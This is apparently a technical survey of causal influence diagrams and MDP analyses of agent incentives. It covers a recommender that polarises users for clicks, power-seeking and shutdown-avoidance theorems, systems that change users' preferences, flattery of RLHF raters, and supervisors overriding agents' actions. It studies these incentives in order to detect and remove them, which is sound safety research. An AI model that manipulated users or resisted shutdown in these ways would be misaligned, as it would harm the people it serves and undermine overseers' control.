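The other concerns what would have happened otherwise. A second clinic could have the same treatment 0, which cures the youngest 40% of patients, but a treatment 1 that cures the next 30%. The recovery rates would still be 0.4 and 0.3, so an MDP with the treatments as actions would be the same for both clinics. But everyone whom treatment 1 cured in the first clinic would also have recovered with treatment 0, whereas nobody it cured in the second would have.

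### A model with counterfactuals

The structural causal influence model (SCIM), which Carey and Everitt later used to define human control, can answer both kinds of question. Formally, it is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ contains a background noise variable for each node, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the noise, which must be independent from node to node. $F$ contains a function for every node except the decisions. Each function computes its node's value from the node's parents and noise, so nothing is random once we know the noise. The agent's policy supplies the missing function at the decision. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function with a constant and leave the other functions unchanged.

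Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts $D$ affect the user's opinion $O$, and $D$ and $O$ both affect the number of clicks $U$. To make the example concrete, suppose all users start out moderate and half of them are suggestible. Political posts polarise the suggestible users, and nothing else changes anyone's opinion. The click counts are as follows.

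| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 2 |
| Political posts | 4 | 7 |

Apolitical posts get 5 clicks from everyone. Political posts get 7 from suggestible users and 4 from the rest, for an average of 5.5, so the best policy is to show political posts.

To find out how much of this comes from changing opinions, we can use a nested counterfactual, in which one hypothetical value is fed into another:

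$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, which includes whether the user is suggestible. With $d$ as "apolitical", the calculation has three steps.

1. Take a user with a particular $\varepsilon$.
2. Work out the opinion they would have after apolitical posts, which is moderate for everyone.
3. Fix that opinion, show the political posts that the policy actually chose, and count the clicks.

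The result is 4. The effect on opinions is therefore worth 1.5 clicks, and without it political posts would do worse than apolitical ones.

The system's owner usually could not measure this number directly, because the same user would have to see political posts while forming the opinion of someone who saw apolitical ones. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, point out more generally that a counterfactual can be well defined even when no experiment can measure it. Some systems let an experimenter feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms, but for others the answer depends on having the right functions in the causal model.

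### Which variables carry information about which

Three of the four tests depend on whether observing one variable can give the agent useful information about another. D-separation is the standard way to check this on a graph. The fitness-tracker diagram from the first section can serve as an example. It has four arrows: activity → step count, activity → fitness, step count → recommendation, and recommendation → fitness.

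We look at every path between two variables, including paths that go against the arrows. Whether information can pass along a path depends on which variables we already know and on the pattern of arrows at each node.

| Pattern | Example | When information can pass |
|---|---|---|
| chain | step count → recommendation → fitness | if we don't know the middle variable |
| fork | step count ← activity → fitness | if we don't know the middle variable |
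| collider | activity → fitness ← recommendation | if we know the middle variable or something it affects |

A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. Knowing the recommendation blocks the chain from step count to fitness, but the fork through activity is still open, so the step count can still help us predict fitness. If we also know the user's activity, both paths are blocked and the step count no longer helps.

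Observing a collider can instead make its causes dependent. Among users with the same step count, activity and the recommendation are unrelated. But if we also learn that one of these users is unfit despite a sensible recommendation, we can infer that they are probably inactive.

If two variables are d-separated, they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If they are not d-separated, they are dependent in at least one such distribution.

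### What the agent would like to see, and what it reacts to

The other main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predictor sees the student's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The diagram is

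$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction},$$

with information links from gender and high school to the prediction.

A variable $X$ has **value of information** if seeing $X$ before deciding raises the agent's maximum expected utility. This only makes sense for variables that the decision does not affect. To test for it, we add an information link from $X$ to the decision. If the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate $X$ from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, $X$ has no value of information. This test also works for influence diagrams that are not causal.

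High school passes the test because its path through education to the grade is open. Gender fails because its only path to accuracy goes through the prediction. Race also fails because the predictor already receives high school as an input, which blocks the path from race to the grade.

A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it, that is, if intervening on the variable would change the decision for some setting of the noise. The agent doesn't have to observe the variable. To test for a response incentive, we delete the information links from observations that fail the value-of-information test, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Race has such a path through the high school, but gender doesn't because we deleted its information link.

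By one common definition of fairness, a prediction is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the student's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when race has a response incentive. An older test only checks for a directed path from the sensitive attribute to the decision in the original diagram. It also flags gender, because a predictor could use gender, even though optimal prediction doesn't require it.

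As a remedy, the paper suggests hiding the high school from the predictor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other attend a strong school. Students from the strong school get a high grade with probability 0.9, and other students with probability 0.3.

| What the predictor sees | Best accuracy | Gain from also seeing race | Response incentive on race |
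|---|---|---|---|
| gender and high school | 0.80 | 0 | yes |
| gender only | 0.60 | 0.08 | no |

When the high school is an input to the predictor, race has no value of information but still affects the predictions. When the school is hidden, the predictor treats everyone alike, but race now has value of information, so the predictor would use it if it were available. Race might then affect the predictions again if some other input turned out to be correlated with it. The table also shows that hiding the school makes the predictor much less accurate, which can't be read from the diagram.

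In other cases a response incentive is desirable. For example, a designer wants a robot to respond to its shutdown button, and in the off-switch game the robot does so because the human's decision carries information about $U$.

### What the agent would like to control, and what it can

A variable $X$ has **value of control** if the agent could do better by choosing the function that determines $X$. Let $V(g)$ be the highest expected utility the agent can reach when the function $g$ determines $X$, and let $f$ be $X$'s actual function. Then $X$ has value of control if $V(g) > V(f)$ for some $g$ that uses only the existing parents and noise of $X$. To test for this, we delete the useless information links, as before, and look for a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

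The full recommender diagram adds two nodes to the small version, the user's original opinions and a model of the user. The original opinions affect both the model and the user's later opinions, and the recommender sees the model when it chooses posts. Every node except the decision passes the test. For example, the recommender would do better if it could choose its users' original opinions, but it cannot.

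Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object to using value of control to describe an agent's incentives, as the 2019 paper with the fitness tracker had done. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. They propose a narrower concept, now called an **instrumental control incentive**. There is one on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ that the agent could make and an alternative decision $d$ such that

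$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what the total would be if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it. The test is the path rule, which requires a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the numerical example, the right-hand side is 5.5 and the left-hand side is 4 for apolitical posts, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

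Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference between controlling and responding with a lecturer who wants good test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can neither change it nor know about it in advance, and so has no incentive to control or respond to it. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class and responds to that number because it is relevant. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their latest paper, but has no incentive to respond to them because they are irrelevant.

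Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path from the posts through later opinions to the utility. In the numerical example, the model predicts that a moderate user will give apolitical posts 5 clicks and political ones 4, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. It gets 5 real clicks, compared with 5.5 under the manipulative policy.

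The predictions have to describe the original user. A model trained on long sessions might learn that political posts become popular after a while, and so reward the recommender for the polarisation it was meant to ignore. The researchers suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered by itself. The posts may still change people's opinions, but the recommender no longer has an incentive to change them.

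The definition also covers incentives not to manipulate. If only 30% of users were suggestible, political posts would average 4.9 clicks, and the recommender would do better to show apolitical ones, which leave opinions unchanged. If those apolitical posts changed opinions as political posts do, their average would fall from 5 clicks to 4.1. The two sides of the formula still differ, so the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, but here it is a reason not to polarise anyone. Finding such an incentive is therefore not enough to predict manipulation. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a narrower concept of intention, which covers only the variables that determine what the agent does, but Everitt and colleagues consider its definition incomplete.

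### What a path proves

All four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no SCIM with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out the incentive, at least one SCIM with that graph has it. This makes precise the earlier point that a diagram can show an incentive is absent, but never that one is present.

For instrumental control incentives, both halves have short proofs. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ whatever the noise. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ doesn't change the total utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. If a path does lead from the decision through $X$ to a utility, we can let every variable along it copy the one before and set everything else to 0. The utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The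 best choice is 1, and replacing its effect on $X$ with the effect of choosing 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

The completeness proof for value of information is harder, because a variable can be statistically related to the utility without helping the agent choose. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this. Their proof constructs a model in which the agent needs the information. In a simple example, two coins are each worth +1 or −1. The agent also chooses +1 or −1, and its utility is its choice multiplied by the second coin. It sees the first coin and the product of the two coins. Neither observation helps by itself, but together they reveal the second coin and raise the agent's expected utility from 0 to 1. No arrow leads from the first coin to the second or to the utility. The first coin is connected to them through the product, which is a collider,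 and observing the product opens that path.

If a share $p$ of users is suggestible, political posts average $4 + 3p$ clicks, so the recommender should show them whenever $p$ is above 1/3. Solving an MDP with $p = 0.5$ gives the best action and its exact advantage, half a click (5.5 against 5). But that answer holds only for that value of $p$, and the two rewards contain no information about opinions. The diagram is the same for every $p$ and shows that opinions could matter, but not how much.

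Everitt and colleagues accept that their tests cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that diagrams are poorly suited to cases where the causal relationships themselves change. The tests also depend on the modeller drawing the right arrows, which is easier when the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. If every user were so suggestible that the posts completely determined their opinions, a diagram in which clicks depended only on the posts would fit all the data the recommender could collect under any policy. That diagram would have no arrow from opinions to clicks, so the tests would find no incentive for the recommender to change opinions.

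A modeller who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the diagram can draw it. Adding arrows never makes a possible instrumental control incentive look impossible, but a diagram with every arrow rules out almost nothing. Park and Lee face a similar uncertainty when they use a graph to discard actions before an agent starts learning. Their method keeps at least one optimal action for every model that fits the graph. Observational data often fit several graphs equally well, so they extend the method to keep every action that might be best under at least one of them. An incentive test could likewise rule out an incentive only if the path it requires is missing from every candidate graph.

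### More than one decision

The definitions above apply only to diagrams with a single decision, such as those for a predictor or a recommender that acts once. They can also apply to an MDP if the decision is the choice of a whole policy. In the unrolled diagram, we add a decision node for the policy, with an arrow to every action, and turn each action into a chance node whose value is given by the policy and the current state. The old information links become ordinary arrows.

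The path rule still works in this diagram. If the agent can gain by influencing the state at step 5, a path runs from the policy through some earlier action and that state to a reward. But the test applies to the whole policy, so it doesn't show which action gives the agent the incentive.

The other tests are more limited, because the agent chooses its policy before it sees anything. No arrow enters the policy node, so no variable can have a response incentive. If a robot obeys a shutdown instruction at step 5, its action responds to the instruction, but the policy it chose at the start does not. The test would therefore find no response incentive on the shutdown button even for a perfectly obedient robot. Value of information covers only what the agent would gain by knowing something before it chose its policy, such as whether a lock is faulty, and not what it would gain from a test result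 that depends on its own actions.

A single policy node also has only one set of utilities, so it can't represent an agent that tries to stop its later self from adopting a different reward function. This is why the diagrams of reward tampering treat each step as a separate player.

Another approach is to fix the policies for all decisions but one and analyse the remaining decision. The result then depends on which policies we fix. Suppose the assistant with two products is judged by what the user really wants. If it always makes the product the user reports wanting, its first action has an instrumental control incentive on the report, because a false report lowers the chance that the product matches what the user wants. If it always makes product a, the report doesn't affect its score, so the incentive is absent.

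In 2022, Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt extended the value-of-information test to diagrams with several decisions and proved it complete. Their result requires the diagram to be soluble, meaning that we can optimise the decisions one at a time, in a suitable order, without knowing the policies we have yet to choose. The two-product assistant meets this condition if it remembers its first action, but the forgetful version from the section on influence diagrams does not. Its best response to the report "a" depends on whether it usually asks or presses, and whether it should ask depends on how it will respond.

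### Where the utility's arrows come from

The four tests take the arrows into the utility nodes as given. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, asks which arrows ought to be there. For probabilities, the causal Markov condition connects a causal graph to independence: once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its effects tells us any more about it. Vassend proposes a mirror image for value. The value of $x$ given $y$ is what $x$ adds when $y$ is already in place:

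$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y).$$

Once we take a variable's direct effects as given, the value it adds should not depend on anything else except its causes.

In Vassend's example, an antibiotic relieves symptoms but can cause an adverse reaction, and a risk factor makes that reaction more likely. Before treatment, the risk factor is relevant to whether the antibiotic is worth taking. But if we assume either that the patient will have the reaction or that they won't, the risk factor should make no difference to the antibiotic's value. And if researchers found that the factor does not cause the reaction, doctors should stop considering it. The rule requires a graph that includes every shared effect of its variables. Without the reaction in the graph, the risk factor would look irrelevant from the start.

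The corresponding graphical test is d-separation with all the arrows reversed. For a chain of states in which each adds a fixed reward, the condition gives the sum used in dynamic programming, where the value of a run is the first reward plus the value of the rest. To apply the condition to an influence diagram, one draws a utility node for each variable that has value of its own, with arrows into the node from that variable and its direct effects.

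This rule is about what a decision maker should value, and Vassend derives it from assumptions, including that we should judge an intervention only by its effects. It could help a designer write down the intended reward function, but the implemented reward function is whatever the program computes, which can break the rule. To analyse a machine's incentives, a modeller has to draw arrows that match the dependencies in the actual program.

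### Does a causal MDP make the diagram unnecessary?

A table of transition probabilities and rewards can describe either what an observer sees or what an agent can bring about, and the table doesn't show which. Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this with a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock. The records leave out operating errors, which affect the manager's decision, the profit and the next day's stock. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and decision, so no policy looks better than another.

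An agent that makes the decisions itself would find that restocking exactly when the shop is full earns 0.82 a day, while restocking exactly when it is empty earns 0.18. The example is contrived, since restocking a full shop is the better policy, but the numbers are consistent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's total is 1 and the agent's best total is 8.2. Both the records and the agent's experiments satisfy the Markov property and can be written as an ordinary MDP. More records wouldn't help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that another environment with the same causal diagram could produce the same records even though its actions had different effects.

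They solve this by giving the MDP causal semantics. A causal decision model consists of a structural causal model of the environment, a policy space and a reward function. The policy space lists the variables that the agent sets and what it can see when it sets each one. An MDP and a POMDP can then share an environment and differ only in their policy spaces.

A causal decision model is very close to a SCIM. Its policy space corresponds to the SCIM's information links, and the variables that feed its reward function correspond to utility nodes. The main differences are that a causal decision model allows several variables to share a hidden cause, which a SCIM would have to show as a node, and that it includes a function for how people or other agents act when the agent is only watching, whereas a SCIM doesn't specify how the decision is made until the agent chooses a policy.

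Causal semantics alone are not enough to identify incentives, though. A causal MDP whose state is a single variable is no more helpful than the single state node in the dishwashing example. To ask about the user's opinion, the modeller has to give the opinion its own variable and function. Anyone can then derive the diagram from the factored causal MDP by drawing an arrow wherever a function uses a variable, so a separate diagram would add no information.

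A designer can also use the factored model to calculate quantities that the diagram can't show, such as how many clicks the recommender gains by changing opinions, but must first specify every function and the distribution of the noise. A designer choosing between real and predicted clicks as the reward may have none of these, but can still see from the diagram that using predicted clicks removes the path through the user's later opinions.

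## From 2021: incentives found in MDPs without a causal graph

A flat MDP has no named variables, so we can't ask what an agent gains by influencing one of them. But it does specify which states the agent can reach from its current state. This is enough to study one of the oldest worries about advanced AI, that agents with very different goals would all try to gain power and avoid shutdown.

### Counting reward functions

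Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state where it is switched off forever. If it goes right, it reaches a hallway, from which it can go to room A or room B and stay there. The run is so long that only the final state matters. We don't know the reward function, but we can consider every way of assigning rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
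|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

Going right is best under four of the six reward functions, although none of them explicitly rewards survival. With ten rooms on the right, it would be best under ten elevenths of the reward functions.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published in 2021. If a reward function makes left strictly better, being off has a higher reward than either room. Swapping the rewards of "off" and room A gives room A the highest reward, so right becomes better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right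 as left. This symmetry argument works whenever the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

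$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

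Turner and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run. They prove that, for any given resting state, ending up somewhere else is best under most rearrangements of the reward function. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when going left means death. Going another way keeps thousands of possible endings open, so it is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

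### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the full state. Turner and colleagues expect similar results for other agents but stress that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power, as the paper defines it, would take it away from others.

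Seeking power isn't always optimal either. In one of their examples, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because passing through the other would be a detour. The theorem about resting states also applies to harmless ones. Most reward functions give a robot no reason to stand for ever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, and shutdown differs from standing there only in that the robot can't leave it.

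The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the agent at the fork could choose among five postures when switched off, and each counted as a separate state, left would lead to five final states and right to two, so five sevenths of the possible orders would favour shutdown. Dividing the two rooms by posture as well would restore the original two thirds, but nothing in a flat MDP requires the modeller to be consistent.

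"Most" also gives every rearrangement the same weight, whereas designers choose reward functions with care. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and requires only that changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choice. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. The procedure doesn't maximise anything, but swapping 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. When one set of outcomes is larger than another, a retargetable decision-maker ends up in the larger set for most settings of its parameter. This result doesn't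 apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Philosophers have questioned how much follows from this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Gallow's argument that agents with randomly selected desires would only be biased towards particular choices, not guaranteed to make them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that the argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong form of the claim that agents with different goals converge on seeking power, and that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish such a claim. The fork supports this conclusion, since a two-thirds majority for avoiding one state falls far short of showing that a particular system would try to disempower humanity.

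*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this often doesn't help to predict behaviour, because in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. If left led to two rooms of its own, for example, neither move would keep more options open, so the symmetry argument would favour neither. The paper argues that the idea is likely to predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. On this view, the theorems are of little use for predicting behaviour outside rare choices with very high stakes.

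### Why a causal influence diagram hides this result

A causal influence diagram of the fork has three state nodes, one for each step, along with two decision nodes and a utility node. It would look the same if left led to a thousand rooms and right to the off switch, because the number of final states that remain reachable depends on the functions at the state nodes, which the diagram doesn't show. The path rule shows only that the agent may have a reason to influence the second state, which is true at almost any fork.

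The diagram also describes an agent with one objective, whereas the theorem compares many. A modeller can add a chance node for the reward function, with information links to both decisions so that the agent knows which function it has. The model can then reproduce the power calculation, giving an expected utility of 2/3 if we intervene to put the agent in the hallway and 1/2 if we intervene to switch it off. But these numbers again come from the model's functions, not the graph.

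The MDP result has the opposite weakness. It shows that most reward functions favour staying on, but not whether the agent would do so by disabling a switch, misleading its operator or working well enough that nobody wants to stop it. To distinguish these cases, we need variables for the switch and the operator's beliefs.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The power theorems cover every reward function on the given states, but there are tasks that none of these functions captures. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that depend only on the current step. In one example, a designer wants an agent with two states and two actions to use each action in exactly one state.

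To make this concrete, suppose a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and lights a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer wants the two rooms to have different colours but doesn't care which room is red. The state is just the room. Let $V(x,y)$ be the return from lighting colour $x$ in the kitchen and $y$ in the hall. Whatever rewards the designer chooses,

$$V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue}),$$

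because both sides add up the same four rewards with the same discounting. If each policy on the left were better than each policy on the right, the left side would be larger. So no reward function makes exactly the two acceptable policies best.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They also found tasks that a designer can express in each of several environments separately, but not with a single reward function for all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable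 to write a suitable reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, every history can be given a numerical utility $u$. The reward for each step can then be defined as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on the whole past.

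For a reward that depends only on the current step, they add a fifth axiom. Putting a step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. The lamps break the fifth axiom. By themselves, "red in the hall" and "blue in the hall" are equally good. After "red in the kitchen", blue is better. The difference has grown from zero, and no factor can do that.

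### Two ways to make the reward depend on the past

One fix is to add the last colour used to the state. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new colour differs from the last. Both acceptable policies earn this reward at every step after the first. The number of states rises from two to five, with one starting state in the kitchen and four combinations of room and previous colour.

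In an influence diagram, the modeller can instead keep the state nodes unchanged and draw arrows from the previous and current actions to each utility node. The arrows show that each action affects how the next one is scored. The problem is no easier to solve, because translating the diagram into a POMDP puts the previous colour back into the state.

The diagram does separate what the robot remembers from what its score depends on, which the enlarged MDP combines. In the MDP, the robot sees the whole state, so it must know the last colour. In the diagram, the score can depend on that colour without an information link from it to the next decision. A robot that forgets the last colour can still score perfectly by always lighting red in the kitchen and blue in the hall. A POMDP can also separate memory from scoring, by putting the last colour in a part of the state that the robot doesn't observe.

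Another possibility is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of reward signals characterises it.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, however the state is changed. The first of the four standard axioms requires that, for every pair of options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, but some people think that values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that reward can express every goal has to reject incomparable and incommensurable goals. An influence diagram with ordinary utility nodes has the same limitation, because it also adds all utilities into one number.

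### When the user's preferences change

The lamp task has one fixed standard, even if that standard refers to the past. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose standards change, partly because of what an AI system does. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning everything about them that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. The transition function

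$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets each action change both the world and the person.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views if the system later does nothing. The original Bob assigns a reward of 10 to doing nothing and −100 to showing the theories. The converted Bob assigns −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. The totals over three steps are as follows.

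| Who evaluates each step | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| the original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| the converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. Even though the transition probabilities and rewards are all known, the designer still has to decide which of these reward functions should count when evaluating a policy.

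They compare eight objectives. A second example, about Derek, shows faults that Bob's case doesn't. Derek most wants to be a poet, but if his assistant encourages him to become one, he will be unhappy and dislike the life he has chosen. The last two columns show what the best policy does when each man starts with his original views.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? |
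|---|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | the person at each step | yes | no |
| final reward | the person at the end | yes | yes |
| initial reward | the person at the start | no | yes |
| natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the system | no | yes |
| constrained real-time | the person at each step, but the system may not alter how they change | no | no |
| myopic reward | the person now, for one step only | no | yes |
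| privileged reward | one version of the person, chosen by the designer | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| unambiguous improvement | every version must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | no | no |

The two objectives that leave both men alone can also prevent useful influence, such as that of a tutor or therapist. Under the constrained objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. Under unambiguous improvement, a system may influence people if every version of them would benefit, but a single version's objection can rule out everything except inaction.

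The other objectives can all favour influence that someone has reason to object to. Initial reward seems safe for Bob unless he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. In that case, the system keeps him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues find that existing methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time are close to real-time reward. RLHF, in which people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, is close to final reward, which would help explain why chatbots flatter their raters.

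Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. With real-time reward, converting Bob is worthwhile only over three steps or more, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But in another example, clickbait raises a user's reward now and damages their trust later. A recommender with a short horizon chooses it, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it.

Even if the real-time rewards are right, they don't settle whether the converted Bob is better off or whether the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that those conclusions require adding up a person's rewards over time and comparing the scores of different versions of that person, and philosophers dispute both steps. They also describe a personal trainer that can nudge Diana into exercising when she is tired. She dislikes being nudged then, but wants it once she has energy. Her rewards are the same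 as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone is relying on something outside the model, so no objective defined only on the model's structure can give the right answer in both cases.

### Fixed and changing reward parameters

Adding $\theta$ to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't settle whose evaluation counts. Such a model is most naturally read as scoring each step with the current $\theta$, which is real-time reward, the objective that converts Bob. But once the designer has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent it. Carroll and colleagues prove this by putting the whole history into the state and giving the total as reward at the end. This is the fix used for the lamps, extended to the whole history.

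An assistance game fixes the human's preferences $\theta$ at the start, so the robot has only one set of preferences to learn. That assumption could mislead the robot in Bob's case. If Bob starts asking for conspiracy theories after seeing some, the robot will take this as evidence that he wanted them all along.

The modeller could let the human's preferences change during the game, but would then have to choose among the same objectives. Alternatively, $\theta$ could stand for something deeper and fixed, such as how Bob would want his own views to develop. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single true reward function of this kind, or that anyone could learn it if they did.

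A causal influence diagram can at least show which of Bob's views the reward depends on. Suppose the diagram has a node for his views at each step. Under real-time reward, each utility node has an arrow from his views at that step. Under initial reward, the arrows come only from his first views, and under final reward, only from his last. With real-time and final reward, a path runs from the system's actions through Bob's later views to its utility. With initial reward there is no such path, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those views.

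The system may still change the person. Suppose Derek keeps writing only because the assistant encourages him. The best policy then causes his later misery, even though that misery lies on no path to the initial reward. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence covers this case because it compares how the person changes with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. The path rule does not cover it, because Derek's misery is a side effect and not a means to reward.

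## From 2021: whether a trained system follows the diagram drawn for it

Most predictions in the earlier sections concern an agent that follows the best policy for its model. But real agents are trained, and training may produce a different policy. Readers of the 2019 comparison of frameworks had already doubted that a trained system keeps pursuing its training reward. From 2021, researchers worked out which diagram a given learning algorithm optimises, which parts of a system count as decisions, and what a capable system must know.

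### Actions that someone else can change

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that do not always carry out the action they choose. A supervisor may override a dangerous choice, or a damaged motor may turn the wrong way. The paper extends the MDP to a modified-action MDP (MAMDP), $(S, A, T, P_A, R, \gamma)$. The new function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$.

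The function covers the interruptions that Orseau and Armstrong studied. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can also describe a supervisor who, before letting the agent act, checks how it would behave elsewhere or examines the inside of its neural network.

Reinforcement learning has several standard objectives, which all lead to the same policies in an ordinary MDP. One is to judge a whole policy by the total reward it earns. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards those that earn more. Most algorithms instead learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and choose the action with the highest value. They build it from the immediate reward and the value of the next action:

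$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

The algorithms differ in which next action $a'$ they put into this formula. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value, while Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses an action from the current policy. In a MAMDP, that could mean either the action drawn from the policy or the one actually taken, so Langlois and Everitt test both versions of Sarsa.

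| Objective | Next action in the formula | Algorithm | What the policy is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward maximisation | none, since it uses only total reward | evolution strategies | the MAMDP |
| Bellman optimality | the one with the highest value | Q-learning | the MDP without modifications |
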